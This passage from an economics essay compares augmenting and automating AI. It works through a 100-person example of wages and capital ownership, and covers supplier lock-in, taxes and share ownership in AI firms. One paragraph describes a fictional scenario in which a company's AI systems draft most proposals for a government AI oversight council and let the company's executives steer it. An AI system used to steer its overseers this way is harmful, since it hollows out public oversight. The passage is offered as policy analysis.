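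Feedback from users may give the developer a more lasting advantage than subscriptions. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead of open models by training directly on this feedback. A mechanic provides it by correcting an assistant's diagnosis. If 1,000 mechanics each make five corrections a day for 250 working days, they produce 1.25 million a year. An augmenting tool may collect more expertise than an automating one, because an expert is there to correct it. If the developer's contract with the airline lets it train on those corrections, augmentation today could supply the training data for automation later and lengthen the open-weight lag.

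Users can also become dependent on one supplier. Suppose a rival offers an equally good assistant for $40 per mechanic each month, but retraining each mechanic to use it would cost $600. For an airline that plans two years ahead, retraining adds $25 a month to the rival's price, so the current supplier can charge up to $65 without losing the airline. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes dependence as most dangerous when a service is important and hard to replace, its provider makes decisions that outsiders can't inspect, and nobody can effectively challenge those decisions.

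Governments could become dependent in the same way. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, a company called Apex AI has only three of the nine seats on a council that oversees American AI development, but the council relies on Apex's systems for advice, analysis and security. By 2035 the AI systems of Apex and an allied company draft most proposals, and their executives can steer the council without overruling it. The other members keep their seats and have better tools than any previous officials, so they are nominally augmented.

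### Comparing aims with ownership

A hypothetical country of 100 people who all earn the same pay can show whether the type of AI or the ownership of capital matters more. With augmenting AI, the country produces $11 million a year and workers receive 60 percent. With automating AI, it produces $15 million and workers receive 20 percent. In both cases, the rest goes to owners of capital. If ownership is concentrated, ten people own 90 percent of the capital and the other 90 share the remainder equally. If it is dispersed, everyone owns the same amount.

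| | Concentrated ownership | Dispersed ownership |
|---|---|---|
| **Augmenting AI** | 90 people get $66,000 in pay + $4,900 from capital = **$70,900** each; ten owners get $462,000 each | Everyone gets $66,000 in pay + $44,000 from capital = **$110,000** |
| **Automating AI** | 90 people get $30,000 in pay + $13,300 from capital = **$43,300** each; ten owners get $1.11 million each | Everyone gets $30,000 in pay + $120,000 from capital = **$150,000** |

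In this example, dispersing ownership raises most people's income by $39,100 with augmenting AI and by $106,700 with automating AI. Switching from automating to augmenting AI raises their income by $27,600 if ownership is concentrated but lowers it by $40,000 if ownership is dispersed, so whether most people should want augmentation depends on ownership. Overall, ownership makes a larger difference than the type of AI.

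The comparison is unfair to augmentation, however, because most governments would attempt far less than a move from very unequal to perfectly equal ownership. Suppose the 90 people came to own 20 percent of the capital rather than 10. With automating AI, each would gain $13,300, about half as much as from a switch to augmenting AI. Automating AI would give them the higher income only if they owned more than about 43 percent.

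That threshold depends heavily on how much more automation produces. If automating AI raised output only to $11.5 million, the 90 people would need to own about 81 percent of the capital to be better off with it. If machines did all the work, nobody would earn wages, and income would depend entirely on ownership and public transfers. Aiming to augment work therefore matters most while wages are still a large part of income and full automation would add little output.

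Capital ownership and the choice between automation and augmentation also affect each other. People with good wages can save and buy shares, so augmentation now could lead to more dispersed ownership later. Owners who already control most of the capital may prefer automation, since it raises their income from $462,000 to $1.11 million each. The industry's aims might therefore help a forecaster predict future ownership, although current ownership would be a more direct guide.

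### Could everyone share the gains from full automation?

Some people are optimistic about full automation because they expect governments and markets to spread its gains. Taxes could do this even if ownership remained concentrated. If the government in the example taxed capital income at 50 percent and paid everyone an equal share of the proceeds, the 90 people would each have $96,700 with automating AI and $90,400 with augmenting AI. The two incomes are equal at a tax of about 41 percent, and above that rate most people are better off with automation.

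The calculation assumes that owners would not invest less or move their capital abroad, and that the government would keep making the payments after people had lost the bargaining power that comes from work. Without such a transfer, concentrated ownership can leave most people behind even in a growing economy. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* cites models by Moll and colleagues (2022) in which automation raises both productivity and inequality when few people own capital and new tasks appear slowly.

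Competition could spread the gains by lowering prices. If several companies sell similar AI and open models are close behind, an airline that automates its repairs pays little for the software, and rival airlines force it to pass on the savings as cheaper tickets. Hadshar also suggests that widely available AI could reduce differences in people's abilities and help governments find out what citizens want. But competition between AI companies doesn't help customers much if something else stays scarce. Chips and power stations can't be copied as cheaply as software, so their owners might collect the gains instead.

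Broad share ownership would give people a direct claim on profits wherever in the industry they arose, but not necessarily control. Anthropic became a public company in November 2026, so a mechanics' pension fund can now buy its shares. But Mowshowitz expects a special class of share to let the founders largely run the company indefinitely, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust set up to oversee its mission. The mechanics could receive a growing income from Anthropic and have almost no say in what it builds or who may use it.
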